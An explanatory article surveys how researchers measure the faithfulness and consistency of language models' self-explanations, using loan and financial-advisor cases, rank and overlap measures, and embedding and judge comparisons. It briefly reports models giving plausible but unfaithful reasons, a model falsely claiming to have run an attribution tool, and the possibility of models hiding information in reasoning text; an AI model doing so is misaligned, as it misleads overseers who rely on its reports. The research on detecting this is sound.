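# Measuring the quality of model explanations by comparing them

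## What is being compared when a model is asked to explain its choices?

A large language model is a program that is trained on text and writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can choose between options and give reasons for its choice. Researchers call those reasons a self-explanation, whether they are written as prose or as a list of factors. People use self-explanations to look for errors in a system and to decide when to overrule it. The law sometimes requires reasons too. In the United States, a creditor who turns down a loan application must send the applicant a list of "principal reasons". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) uses these notices as its case study, since machine learning models now play a part in lending decisions. All these uses depend on the stated reasons being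 the real ones.

Researchers measure the quality of a model's explanations largely by comparison. They may ask the model again, ask it about another case, or ask another model, and then compare the explanations. They may also check an explanation against other evidence, such as what the model does when a detail of the case changes.

In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, a study from the bank BNY, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) gave language models the profile of an invented client and a pool of 13 financial advisors, and asked which advisor was the best match. The profile has 18 fields, including age, occupation, financial goals, investible assets and how the client prefers to communicate. The advisors' records include their practice focus, the assets of a typical client and the generation of clients they serve. The model also had to name, in order, the three client fields that most influenced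 its recommendation.

Suppose the model being examined, called the target model, recommends a retirement specialist and names age, financial goals and investible assets as its reasons. These three fields are its cited factors. The prompt restricted the model to the 18 field names, so it could not write "investible assets" in one explanation and "liquid wealth" in the next.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

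Anyone who knows a little about financial advice will probably find that list sensible. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls this property plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to people. It distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness, and defines a faithful explanation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Later work on language models has largely kept that wording.

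Suppose the target model tends to pick advisors who appear near the top of the pool. An explanation citing the client's age, goals and assets would then be plausible but unfaithful. The faithful explanation would be that the advisor came first in the list, which no client would find a good reason. (The model in the BNY study could not have given that reason, because the permitted names covered only the client's fields.) Faithfulness is also separate from the quality of the recommendation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can get the answer wrong and still explain faithfully how it got there. Such an explanation may be the most useful kind for anyone trying to fix the model.

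Plausibility also depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues give a medical example in which technical vocabulary may persuade a lay reader of a diagnosis, while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines a plausible explanation as one that is convincing, regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation faithful.

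Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation reflects how the model reached that prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because the judge acts on it. Showing that people make better decisions with explanations than without them does not establish that the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with the highlights, because sensible-looking ones accompany correct answers, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the system's decisions.

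They also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no matter. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so a determined critic will always find some input where it differs from the process it describes. For example, three field names cannot describe everything a model does when it matches 18 fields against 13 advisors. It is better to ask how faithful the explanations are for a given model and task, or for a given range of inputs.

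Even a graded definition of faithfulness is incomplete. Shanklin and colleagues describe faithfulness as a common but incompletely specified relation between an explanation and a model. To measure it, one has to decide what the explanation asserts about the model, which comparisons bear on that assertion, and how to combine their results. Their analysis covers explanations that score or select parts of an input, rather than free prose, but the advisor case has the same gaps. The prompt told the model to consider, for each field, both whether the outcome would change if the field were different and whether the field alone would determine the outcome. A reader who sees "age" first in the list could take it as an answer to either question.

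### Reasons written after the choice, and before it

If the model names the advisor before giving its reasons, those reasons are a post hoc explanation, one generated after the choice. If it first writes out its reasoning ("the client is 61 and wants to stop work soon, so...") and then names the advisor, the reasoning is a chain of thought. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) calls these two orders predict-then-explain and explain-then-predict.

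The order in which a model chooses and explains determines which can influence the other. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes each order as a pair of probability distributions. Let *x* be the input (the profile and the pool of advisors), *y* the choice and *z* the explanation. In the post hoc order, the model draws *y* from *p*(*y* | *x*) and then *z* from *p*(*z* | *x*, *y*). The explanation cannot affect the choice, but the model conditions on the chosen advisor's name when it explains, so it may produce reasons that suit the name. With a chain of thought, the model draws *z* from *p*(*z* | *x*) and then *y* from *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*), so the reasoning can shape the choice.

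A chain of thought may not influence the answer, even when the model writes it first. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for chains of thought, distinguishes two ways in which they can be unfaithful. The model may construct the steps to rationalise an answer that was already settled, or the steps may look coherent but have no real causal connection to the question or to the final answer.

A single choice can also come with both kinds of text, since many current models write a reasoning trace, then an answer, and then an explanation for the user. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) therefore tests user-facing explanations and reasoning traces separately. Pawar and colleagues ran GPT-5.4, one of the models they tested, with reasoning switched off and at three levels of reasoning effort. The list of three fields has the same form in every setting, whether or not the model reasoned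 first.

The order of explanation and choice affects what "faithful" can mean. Siegel and colleagues distinguish two senses. Explanatory faithfulness means that the text reflects the model's decision process. Researchers can investigate this for any explanation, whether it comes before or after the choice, and usually do so by altering the input. Causal faithfulness also requires that the choice depend on the text, so only an explanation written before the choice can have it.

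To test for causal dependence, a researcher edits the reasoning but not the question. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) lists several such edits from earlier work: cutting the chain of thought short, inserting a mistake, rewording its opening, or replacing it with rows of dots. In the advisor case, one might change "the client is 61" to "the client is 31" in the reasoning, leave the age in the profile at 61, and see whether the recommendation changes.

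Siegel and colleagues give two reasons for measuring description and dependence separately. First, a capable model may not need the written reasoning to make its choice, so the choice may not depend on the text even if the text describes the decision well. Second, a choice may depend on text that misleads the reader. This could happen if the model's use of words drifts from their ordinary meaning, or if training pressure leads it to hide information in innocent-looking phrasing (steganography). Removing such text would change the choice, but a reader would learn little from it about why the model made that choice.

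### Why there is usually no correct explanation to check against

A model's explanations cannot be graded against a set of correct ones, because nobody understands the model well enough to write that set. For the advisor recommendation, a panel of professionals could perhaps agree on the best match, but they could not say why the model picked the advisor it did. Jacovi and Goldberg make a similar point that people who understood the model well enough to judge its explanations would not need them. A professional's own reasons show what ought to matter in the choice, so scoring the model's explanation by its resemblance to them measures plausibility again. This works especially badly when the model has chosen wrongly, because there may be no sound professional reason for that choice.

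Looking inside the model does not easily provide the missing answer either. Its internal numbers can be inspected if the developer releases them, but they are not labelled with reasons. Parcalabescu and Frank add that even with full access, it is unclear how far the parameters that produce the answer and those that produce the explanation may differ before the explanation stops counting as faithful. Sun concludes that because the decision process is not directly observable, every measure of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions. Sun mentions artificial exceptions, in which tasks are built so that the model's output reveals which intermediate steps must have taken place, but what counts as faithful in such tests still depends on how the task was built.

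So researchers compare. The table sets out the main possibilities for the advisor case.

| What the researcher does | Held fixed | What varies | Set side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the question | Target model, client, advisors, prompt | Only the run | Explanations from one model |
| Rewords the question | Target model, client, advisors | Wording or format of the prompt | Explanations from one model |
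| Asks about a related case | Target model, advisors, prompt | The client | Explanations from one model |
| Asks another model | Client, advisors, prompt | The model that explains | Explanations from different models |
| Traces the inputs behind the answer | Target model and the whole case | The output under analysis | Inputs that drove the choice, and inputs that drove the explanation |
| Observes behaviour on changed cases | Target model, advisors, prompt, the original explanation | One or more of the client's details | The explanation, and the model's new choices |

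Repeating a question, rewording it and asking about a related case all measure explanation consistency, which is the degree to which a model's explanations agree, or at least do not contradict one another. Agreement is the stricter standard. If a model lists age, goals and assets in one run and age, occupation and income in the next, the explanations share only one factor, but both could be true of a choice based on all five. They would contradict each other if, for example, age was decisive in the first and played no part in the second.

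Asking a model the same question twice is useful only if its answers can vary. Most systems pick each token with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature. Pawar and colleagues set the temperature to zero, the least random value. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that identical inputs can still yield different outputs and explanations from run to run, and they warn against treating any single run as definitive evidence.

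Rewording is another source of variation. Models can react to changes in spacing, capitalisation or punctuation that a person would hardly notice. Pawar and colleagues compared 13 ways of requesting the same three reasons, varying the list markers (numbers, letters or bullets), the tone (neutral, assertive, Socratic or analytical) and the format (plain text or structured). According to Herrewijnen and colleagues, asking a model to explain its prediction may also influence the decision. If it does, the researcher obtains reasons for a choice that the model would not otherwise have made.

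The choice may change along with the explanation in any of these comparisons. If a second run recommends a different advisor for different reasons, it does not obviously contradict the first, and both explanations may be faithful. A measure that compares only the reasons will count this as inconsistency.

Researchers can use a second model in two ways. It can make its own recommendation and explain it, or it can receive the target model's recommendation and guess the reasons for it. The guess is a useful baseline. If the second model lists the same three fields without access to the target model, the target model may have written its explanation from general knowledge of what matters in financial advice.

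The remaining comparisons involve more than the explanations themselves. An attribution is a set of numbers that measure how much each part of the input contributed to an output. Parcalabescu and Frank compute one attribution for the model's answer and another for its explanation, and measure how closely they match. They regard a close match as necessary for faithfulness. By that standard, if the client's age drove the recommendation but the explanation drew mostly on the client's occupation, the explanation is faulty, however well it reads.

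Counterfactual inputs test an explanation more directly. These are versions of the original case with one or more details changed, such as the client's age. For each concept in a question, *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares the effect that changing the concept has on the model's answer with the effect that the model's explanations imply it had. It defines faithfulness as the alignment between the two. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* instead measures simulatability, which is how well an observer, in this case another model, can predict the target model's choices on other cases from its explanation.

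Researchers disagree about whether changing a model's input reveals the process inside the model. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that such tests compare outputs with outputs, and so measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. Siegel and colleagues reply that when a change to the input shifts the model's output, the model's reasoning depends on what was changed, and researchers can fairly ask whether the explanation reflects that dependence.

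## How is the difference between two explanations turned into a number?

Suppose a bank's language model refuses a loan, and an analyst asks it three times for the three factors that mattered most, in order. The answers are A (income, debt, age), B (debt, income, age) and C (income, savings, job). Most people would call B a reordering of A and C a different explanation. Only some common measures rate B as closer to A than C is.

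### Sets of factors and ranked lists

The simplest measure ignores order. Top-*k* overlap is the number of factors that two lists share, divided by the length of the lists, *k*:

overlap(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / *k*

A and B share all three factors, so their overlap is 1. A and C share only income, so theirs is 1/3. Jaccard similarity instead divides the number of shared factors by the number of distinct factors in the two lists together, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, which gives 1/5 for A and C. When all the lists have the same length, both measures rank pairs by similarity in the same order, so the choice between them hardly matters. Jaccard is more useful when a model can list any number of factors. If it lists only income in one run, and income plus nine other factors in the next, the Jaccard similarity is 0.1.

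Neither measure reflects the disagreement between A and B about the main reason. Pawar and colleagues use one that does, positional instability, which is the share of positions whose entry changes when the model answers the same question again. The first two positions change between A and B, and the last two change between A and C, so the instability is 2/3 in both cases. The measure therefore doesn't distinguish a reordered list from one with new factors. It can also exaggerate a small change. If savings is added to the front of A and age drops off the end, all three positions change and the instability is 1, the same as for two lists with nothing in common. Replacing "income" with "salary" also counts as a change, and restricting the model to a fixed set of factor names cut the average instability in the advisor task from 0.929 to 0.235.

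Rank correlations measure how far two orderings agree. Spearman's coefficient uses the difference *d* between the two ranks of each factor:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of factors ranked. Income and debt each move by one place between A and B, and age stays put, so Σ*d*² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/24, or 0.5. Kendall's coefficient is the number of pairs of factors that both lists put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. A and B both put income and debt before age but order income and debt differently, so τ is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Both coefficients run from −1, for a complete reversal, to 1.

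These measures of order are coarse when each list has only three factors. Each measure can take only four values, and two random orderings of the same three factors have a one in six chance of being identical. The measures can't be calculated for A and C, which share only one factor. Pawar and colleagues compare order only where two lists share at least two factors, and report the overlap separately. When they compared the explanations of different models in the advisor task, the overlap averaged 0.676 and the agreement on order averaged 0.873. The second average leaves out the lists that differ most, so on its own it would overstate how similar the explanations are.

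Rank correlations work better when a model scores every factor. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) asked three language models whether two records, such as two product listings, described the same thing. They also asked how much each field contributed to the answer. They turned these scores into rankings because the scores were more likely to change from prompt to prompt, then calculated Kendall's coefficient between the rankings from different prompts. ChatGPT-5 averaged about 0.6, which means that, ignoring ties, about four in five pairs of fields kept their order.

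Overlap can also compare two different kinds of explanation. Teofili and colleagues also had the models propose a counterfactual, a change to the records that would reverse the answer, and checked whether the changed fields were the ones the model had scored highly. With the plainest prompt, the fields that ChatGPT-5 changed accounted for 73% of the total score on average, but only 37% of them were among the top-scoring fields. The 73% figure is easy to inflate, since a counterfactual that changed every field would account for 100% of the score.

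### What two random lists would share

An overlap of 1/3 is better than it sounds, because it is twice what guessing would produce on average with 18 factors to choose from, as in the advisor profiles. If two lists of three are drawn at random from 18 factors, each factor on the first list has a 3/18 chance of being on the second, so the lists share 3 × 3/18 = 0.5 factors on average. They share none in 56% of draws, one in 39%, and two or three in the remaining 6% or so.

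| Measure | A and B | A and C | Two random lists from 18 factors (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-*k* overlap | 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Jaccard similarity | 1 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Positional instability (lower means more alike) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Spearman, shared factors only | 0.50 | undefined | 0 |
| Kendall, shared factors only | 0.33 | undefined | 0 |

The overlap expected by chance rises quickly when there are fewer factors to choose from. In a second task, Pawar and colleagues had models rate how risky a prompt was and name the three risk categories that mattered most. The overlap between different models' lists was 0.729, compared with 0.676 in the advisor task. But each prompt contained only three or four of the eight categories, and two models that picked three at random from four would share 2.25 on average, an overlap of 0.75. The higher overlap therefore does not show that the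 models agreed more closely about risk than about advisors.

Random lists also set a low baseline, because models cite some factors more often than others. Suppose a model names age, goals and assets in 80% of its explanations each, regardless of the client, and spreads its remaining citations over the other 15 fields. Explanations for two unrelated clients would then share about 1.9 factors out of three. To test whether a model repeats its reasons for a particular client, researchers should compare the overlap between explanations for that client with the overlap between explanations for different clients, which accounts for the factors the model cites most often.

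### Where the measures came from

Many of these measures entered the field through work on attribution tools, which are separate programs that score how much each feature (part of the input) contributed to a model's prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used these tools. Twenty-two almost always ran several tools on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the tools disagree.

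The interviews also covered what counts as disagreement. Of the 25 data scientists, 21 looked for different top features, 18 for a different order among them, and 19 for a different direction, where a feature counts towards the prediction in one tool's explanation and against it in another's. Sixteen cared about the order of particular features, such as whether salary outranked credit score. Only one thought the raw scores were comparable across tools. LIME, for example, reports the coefficients of a simple linear model fitted around the case, while SHAP splits the predicted probability among the features.

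Krishna and colleagues built six measures from these answers. Feature agreement is the top-*k* overlap above. Rank agreement is the share of positions that hold the same feature, or one minus positional instability. Sign agreement counts shared features that have the same sign, and signed rank agreement also requires the same position. The last two, Spearman's coefficient and the share of feature pairs ranked in the same order, apply to any set of features the user chooses.

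The researchers then ran six attribution tools on models trained on four datasets, which covered criminal defendants, loan applicants, news sentences and photographs. On a neural network that predicted whether a defendant was at high risk of reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of tools produced negative rank correlations for several defendants. On news sentences, rank agreement was mostly below 0.1. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored patches of an image, but two tools that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

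Some of these figures are harder to interpret because explanations can agree by chance. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five features in the defendant data, which has only seven. Two lists of five from seven must share at least three features, and random lists share 3.6 on average, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6 and would average 0.71 by chance. Feature agreement was among the higher of the six scores. The tools agreed less on the loan data, which has 20 features, and Krishna and colleagues suggest the larger number of possible rankings as one reason.

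In a separate online study, practitioners and researchers saw pairs of conflicting explanations and were asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite tool, or did not know how to choose. The measures had shown that the tools conflicted, but did not help people decide which one was right.

Direction is the easiest of these aspects to lose when the same measures are applied to self-explanations. Two loan explanations may both put income first, one because it was too low and the other because it was suspiciously high, and a list of factor names will hide the difference. Rankings of attribution scores can hide it too. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of two sets of scores with a Spearman coefficient of 1.00, because the features have the same order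 by absolute size, but a correlation of −0.83 between the signed scores.

Earlier work looked for how far apart two explanations must be to count as different. In *How Good is your Explanation?*, Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) trained five image classifiers with the same method, each on a different four-fifths of the data. For each image, they took a classifier that had not trained on it and compared the heat map explaining its prediction with the heat maps of classifiers that had. The two explanations should be close if both classifiers labelled the image correctly and far apart if only one did, since the same explanation should not support two opposite answers.

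Fel and colleagues' first measure, MeGe (mean generalizability), is 1/(1 + d), where d is the average distance over the pairs where both classifiers were right. Their second, ReCo (relative consistency), is the highest value, over all possible distance thresholds, of the sum of two proportions minus 1. The first proportion is the share of distances below the threshold that come from pairs where both classifiers were right, and the second is the share above it that come from pairs where only one was. A ReCo score of 1 means that some threshold separates the two groups perfectly. Both scores fell as Fel and colleagues damaged the classifiers by adding noise to their weights or by training them on wrong labels.

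The chosen distance is one minus the absolute value of Spearman's coefficient, so a completely reversed ranking counts as identical to the original. On the loan example, the distance between A and B would be 0.5, while the distance between A and its exact reverse (age, debt, income) would be 0. This may do little harm with heat maps of thousands of pixels, where exact reversals are unlikely, but it would be a serious flaw for a short list of reasons.

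### Comparing free text

Explanations in prose have no list of factors to count. The usual approach is to turn each text into a vector, meaning a row of numbers, and take the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(*u*, *v*) = *u* · *v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. It also works for attributions, and Parcalabescu and Frank use it to compare theirs.

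In the oldest kind of text vector, each number is the count of one word. Take the explanation "The applicant's debt was decisive". Adding "not" reverses its meaning, but five of the six words still match, so the cosine between the two versions is 5/√30, or 0.91. The paraphrase "What the borrower owed settled it" shares only the word "the" with the original and scores 0.18. By this measure, the contradiction is much closer to the original than the paraphrase is. A common refinement called TF-IDF, which Teofili and colleagues used for their counterfactuals, gives less weight to words that appear in many texts, but this does not help here because "not" is one of those words.

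Most researchers now use embeddings, which are vectors from a neural network trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. Embeddings handle paraphrase far better, but negation still causes trouble. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) suggests that this is because embeddings capture topic well, and sentences such as "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" share a topic. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about grants gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original. Negating one of the two sentences raised the similarity to 0.98.

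Any score that tracks wording will tend to rate a reversed instruction as closer to the original than a faithful restatement. Frias (2026) explains in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* that this happens because people usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but tend to replace most of the words when they restate it faithfully. In his test texts, reversals had a word-level Jaccard similarity to the original of about 0.72, and full restatements about 0.06. "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the same instruction beginning "Administer".

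To separate wording from meaning, Frias wrote four variants of each of 20 statements, combining the same or opposite meaning with close or distant wording. He scored nine embedding set-ups by how often they rated a pair with the same meaning as more similar than a pair with opposite meanings, where 0.5 is chance. When he compared close reversals with distant restatements, as they occur in ordinary writing, the score was 0 in 13 of 18 combinations of set-up and task, meaning that every reversal was rated more similar than every restatement. With wording held equal, the scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.815, and the best two set-ups reached 0.79 to 0.90 at telling reversals from paraphrases. Good embeddings therefore carry information about the reversal, but differences in wording outweigh it. The experiment is small, with ten pairs in each cell and a single annotator.

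The same results are evidence against fixed cut-offs. One popular software library treats texts as equivalent above a cosine of 0.8, and another above 0.95. In Frias's tests, the best cut-off for pairs with similar wording differed from the best one for pairs with dissimilar wording by 0.11 to 0.56. Someone comparing two explanations does not know in advance which cut-off to apply. Fel and colleagues at least fitted their cut-off to the data.

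### Asking a classifier or a language model

A more direct approach is to check whether one explanation contradicts the other. Natural language inference (NLI) classifiers do this by labeling whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. A researcher can then report the share of pairs that contradict each other, or treat two explanations as equivalent when each entails the other. Unlike a similarity score, this separates explanations that contradict each other from those that merely differ. For example, A and C are compatible if each lists some of the reasons for the refusal, but they contradict each other if each is meant to give the top three. The classifier can label this pair correctly only if the text makes clear which is meant.

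The classifiers flag many contradictions that aren't real. In *LegalWiz* (2025), a test on self-contradictory legal documents, an NLI classifier found 81.6% of the contradictions, but only 37.3% of the pairs it flagged were contradictory. Combining it with a language model's judgement raised accuracy to 92.0%. The reference set was drawn from the detectors' pooled findings, so it could omit contradictions that they all missed. NLI classifiers may also perform poorly on new material. The one that Frias tested scored 0.831 on one set of texts and 0.533, close to chance, on a separately written set.

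A language model can act as the judge on its own and take the case and the question into account. How well this works depends heavily on the model. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave ten models sets of statements about the positions of fictional places that could not all be true. Llama-3-8B detected the contradiction 9% of the time, GPT-4o 15% and the reasoning model o4-mini 99%. All of these models are now old, but a cheap judge may still miss such contradictions. The order of the texts can also matter. If one statement contradicts another, the second must also contradict the first, but in *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) about one in ten of the language models' contradiction verdicts changed when the two sentences swapped places. Running each comparison in both orders exposes such cases.

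A high detection rate can also mislead. *C2-Faith* (2026) tested how well language models detect altered steps in a chain of reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most, 94.7%, but it also flagged 29.6% of the unaltered chains. o4-mini caught 92.0% and did better once false alarms were subtracted. A judge like DeepSeek-V3.1 would find contradictions between compatible explanations, making the model under examination look less consistent than it is.

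Using several judges does not necessarily solve this, because they may share the same errors. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three language models and three people grade legal analyses. The models agreed moderately with one another on how comprehensive the analyses were (0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), while the people hardly agreed at all (0.09). Each model's grades correlated only weakly with the average human grade (0.16 to 0.33). The paper concludes that the models' grades were consistent with a pattern the models shared rather than with human judgement. That may be right, but an average of three people who barely agree is a poor standard that no judge could have matched closely.

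Judges can also differ because they apply slightly different criteria. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, ran three classifiers over 10,276 reasoning traces in which a planted hint had changed a model's answer, to see whether the trace acknowledged the hint. The classifiers found acknowledgment in 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7% of traces. The lowest figure came from a Claude Sonnet 4 judge, which counted a trace only if it treated the hint as a reason for the answer. The other two methods relied wholly or partly on matching phrases and often accepted a bare mention. For sycophancy hints, in which someone such as a professor suggests the answer, the judge and the 82.6% method agreed on 56.5% of traces, barely more than the 54% expected by chance. The ranking of models also depended on the classifier, with Qwen3.5-27B first of twelve by one method and seventh by another.

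These tests use single texts or short statements, so they are only indirect evidence of whether a language model can compare two full explanations. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) compared fuller explanations in *Frontier models need only one text*. They asked several models whether a person or an AI had written a given text, and had each model list its observations, giving for each one a quotation, the conclusion it pointed to, and its strength. Pairs of models largely cited the same evidence for a text and interpreted it the same way, but they agreed less on which one piece of evidence to single out. A single similarity score for each pair would have averaged these results.

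## Does a model give the same reasons when it is asked again?

The simplest way to use these measures is to ask one model the same question several times. Suppose an analyst gives a model a loan application and asks for a decision and the three factors that mattered most. The analyst repeats this ten or twenty times, pasting the same text into a new conversation each time, then groups the runs by decision and measures how much the reasons agree between each pair of runs in a group. The baseline is the agreement between explanations for different applications.

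Each run needs a new conversation because a language model's output depends on all the text before it. If the analyst asks "why?" twice in one chat, the model draws its second explanation from *p*(*z*₂ | *x*, *y*, *z*₁) and can copy its first explanation, *z*₁. Agreement between the two then shows little more than that the model can repeat itself. Disagreement is also harder to interpret, because the repeated question may suggest that the first answer was unsatisfactory.

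Grouping the runs by decision separates changes in a model's choice from changes in its reasons. Models differ widely in how often their choices change. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) had eight models judge replies to a post three times. GPT-5.5 gave the same judgement in all three runs in 89.8% of cases, and MiniMax-M2.5 did so in 58.5%. Consistency also varies with the question. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), 19 model configurations answered questions about health care decisions ten times each, and the median share of runs with a model's most common answer ranged from 63% to 84% across questions.

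These changes leave much less data to compare. If six of ten runs share a decision, they form only 15 pairs, compared with 45 for all ten. The cases that lose the most runs are probably the difficult ones, where the reasons may also vary most, so a study should report how many runs it dropped.

The request for reasons has to stay the same as well, because it can affect the model's choice. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) had models make risky choices with no explanation, a one-sentence explanation, or a full mathematical explanation. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 chose much the same way in all three settings. Qwen3-30B-Thinking changed its choices significantly when it had to explain them mathematically, but not when it had to explain them in one sentence.

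### The same question, word for word

In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four models check AI-written performance reviews and career statements against yes-or-no rules, such as a limit of 200 words. The models wrote a justification before each verdict and repeated each check 90 times at temperature zero. Verdicts on the same text agreed more than 99% of the time.

Shergadwala compared the justifications by extracting the core of each one (a number, a quotation or a claim), converting it to an embedding, and grouping the nearly identical ones. The stability score is the share of runs in the largest group.

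| What the model had to check | Runs in the largest group |
|---|---|
| The review has at most 200 words | 19% |
| The career statement keeps to its word limit | 30% |
| The career statement is action-oriented | 35% |
| The review avoids absolute terms | 47% |
| The headline is a punchy slogan | 83% |
| The review includes at least two project examples | 96% |
| The review contains a specific phrase about growth | 99% |

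The low scores have different causes. A model might count 185 words in one run and 192 in another. Both counts are under the limit, so the verdict stays the same, but at least one count is wrong. When the model checks whether a statement is action-oriented, it might cite "transform" in one run and "lead" in the next. Those justifications are compatible if both words are in the text, but they lower the score just as the conflicting word counts do.

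The score is probably also lower when a model rewords the same reason. Shergadwala set the cut-off at a cosine similarity of 0.95 so that "155" and "156" would fall into separate groups, and two sentences making the same point about tone can easily fall below that. The score also depends on the number of runs. For the 200-word limit, it was 33% over five runs and 19% over all 90, so scores from studies with different numbers of runs aren't comparable.

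Ordinary answers vary in a similar way. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), DeepSeek answered the same 44 questions about one research paper eight times, each time in a new conversation. The average cosine similarity between runs was 0.92 for factual questions, such as what the publication reference was, and 0.75 for questions about what data the paper used. The average across all questions was 0.66, because answers to open-ended questions varied more. A low stability score may therefore mean only that the question has many acceptable answers.

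There is little evidence from the exact test described above, in which current models give their reasons after the choice. Shergadwala tested models from 2024 or 2025, and they wrote their justifications before choosing. The BNY study of financial advisors comes closer. About a quarter of the listed positions changed when the test was repeated, even with fixed names. Both studies set the temperature to zero, so they probably understate how much explanations vary in everyday use.

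### Different prompts

There is more evidence on what happens when the prompt changes. Teofili and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and the small open model Llama 3.1-8B to judge whether two records described the same thing. They tested three prompts on ten datasets, again at temperature zero. The simplest prompt described the task and the explanations the researchers wanted. Another also asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the last added ten solved examples with explanations.

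ChatGPT-5 ranked the fields most consistently across prompts, with an average Kendall coefficient of about 0.6. The coefficients for Claude and Llama were often between 0 and 0.5, where 0 is the average for random orderings. The text similarity of the models' counterfactuals (changes that would reverse the answer) was high for some datasets and prompts but varied widely.

These differences are hard to attribute to the explanations alone. Step-by-step reasoning may change how a model reaches its answer, and ten solved examples show it what kind of explanation to write. Two different explanations could therefore both be accurate, each for its own prompt. The comparison also covers all the record pairs, so it may include pairs where the prompts led to different answers.

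Teofili and colleagues also compared different types of explanation from the same model. They had the models score whole fields and, separately, the words within them. Averaging the word scores in each field should roughly reproduce the ranking of the fields, but the correlation between the two rankings was often close to zero. With the plainest prompt, the fields that ChatGPT-5 changed in its counterfactuals accounted for 73% of the total score. Its figures were similar with the other prompts, but the averages were only 28% to 43% for Claude and 6% to 34% for Llama. The paper's text describes Claude as better aligned than the other two, which these averages contradict. For single words, no average exceeded 25%.

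Some mismatch is reasonable, because a field can contribute a lot to an answer without being the easiest one to change. The conflict between field and word scores is harder to justify, since both are supposed to measure contributions to the same answer.

Later in the same conversation, the researchers asked the models how they had calculated the scores. Claude gave much the same account for all 20 record pairs. It said that fields that differed counted one way and fields that matched counted the other, with larger scores for more informative fields. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME, an attribution tool, but in several replies it said the numbers were "illustrative placeholders". Llama named a different method from one record to the next. Although Claude described its method consistently, its scores changed more between prompts than ChatGPT-5's did.

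Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Interpretation*, used a milder test that changes only the wording of the prompt. They gave two small open models five paraphrases of each prompt and had them quote the parts of the input that supported their answers. They then hid the quoted words and checked how often the answer changed. In the case they report in detail, this rate had a standard deviation of only about 0.03 across the paraphrases. However, individual explanations can change even when the average over a dataset stays the same. Banerjee and colleagues compared the quoted words directly when they asked for the quotations after the written explanation instead of before it. The Jaccard similarity was 0.78, so two selections of equal length would share about 88% of their words.

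### Different languages

Models sometimes change their answer when a question is translated, though the answer should stay the same. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), models answered yes-or-no ballot questions in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the questions, while a Mistral model did so on 50.0%. Comparing the Mistral model's reasons across languages would often mean comparing reasons for opposite votes.

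In *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026) avoided this by comparing chains of thought only when both answers were correct. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, three sets of reasoning problems in seven languages. For each pair of chains, they matched every step with the most similar step in the other chain. They rescaled the similarities so that 0 is typical of unrelated sentences and 1 is typical of a sentence and its direct translation.

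The average similarity of the steps ranged from 0.50 to 0.63, depending on the model and the problems. Agreement on their order, on a scale like Kendall's, ranged from 0.31 to 0.47. Comparing whole responses with a single cosine similarity gave much higher figures, between 0.77 and 0.86, but bilingual annotators' judgements matched the step-by-step scores better. As a control, Sun and colleagues paraphrased the questions in English. In every combination they tested, two English chains agreed more closely than an English chain and its counterpart in another language, so changing the language has an effect beyond rewording.

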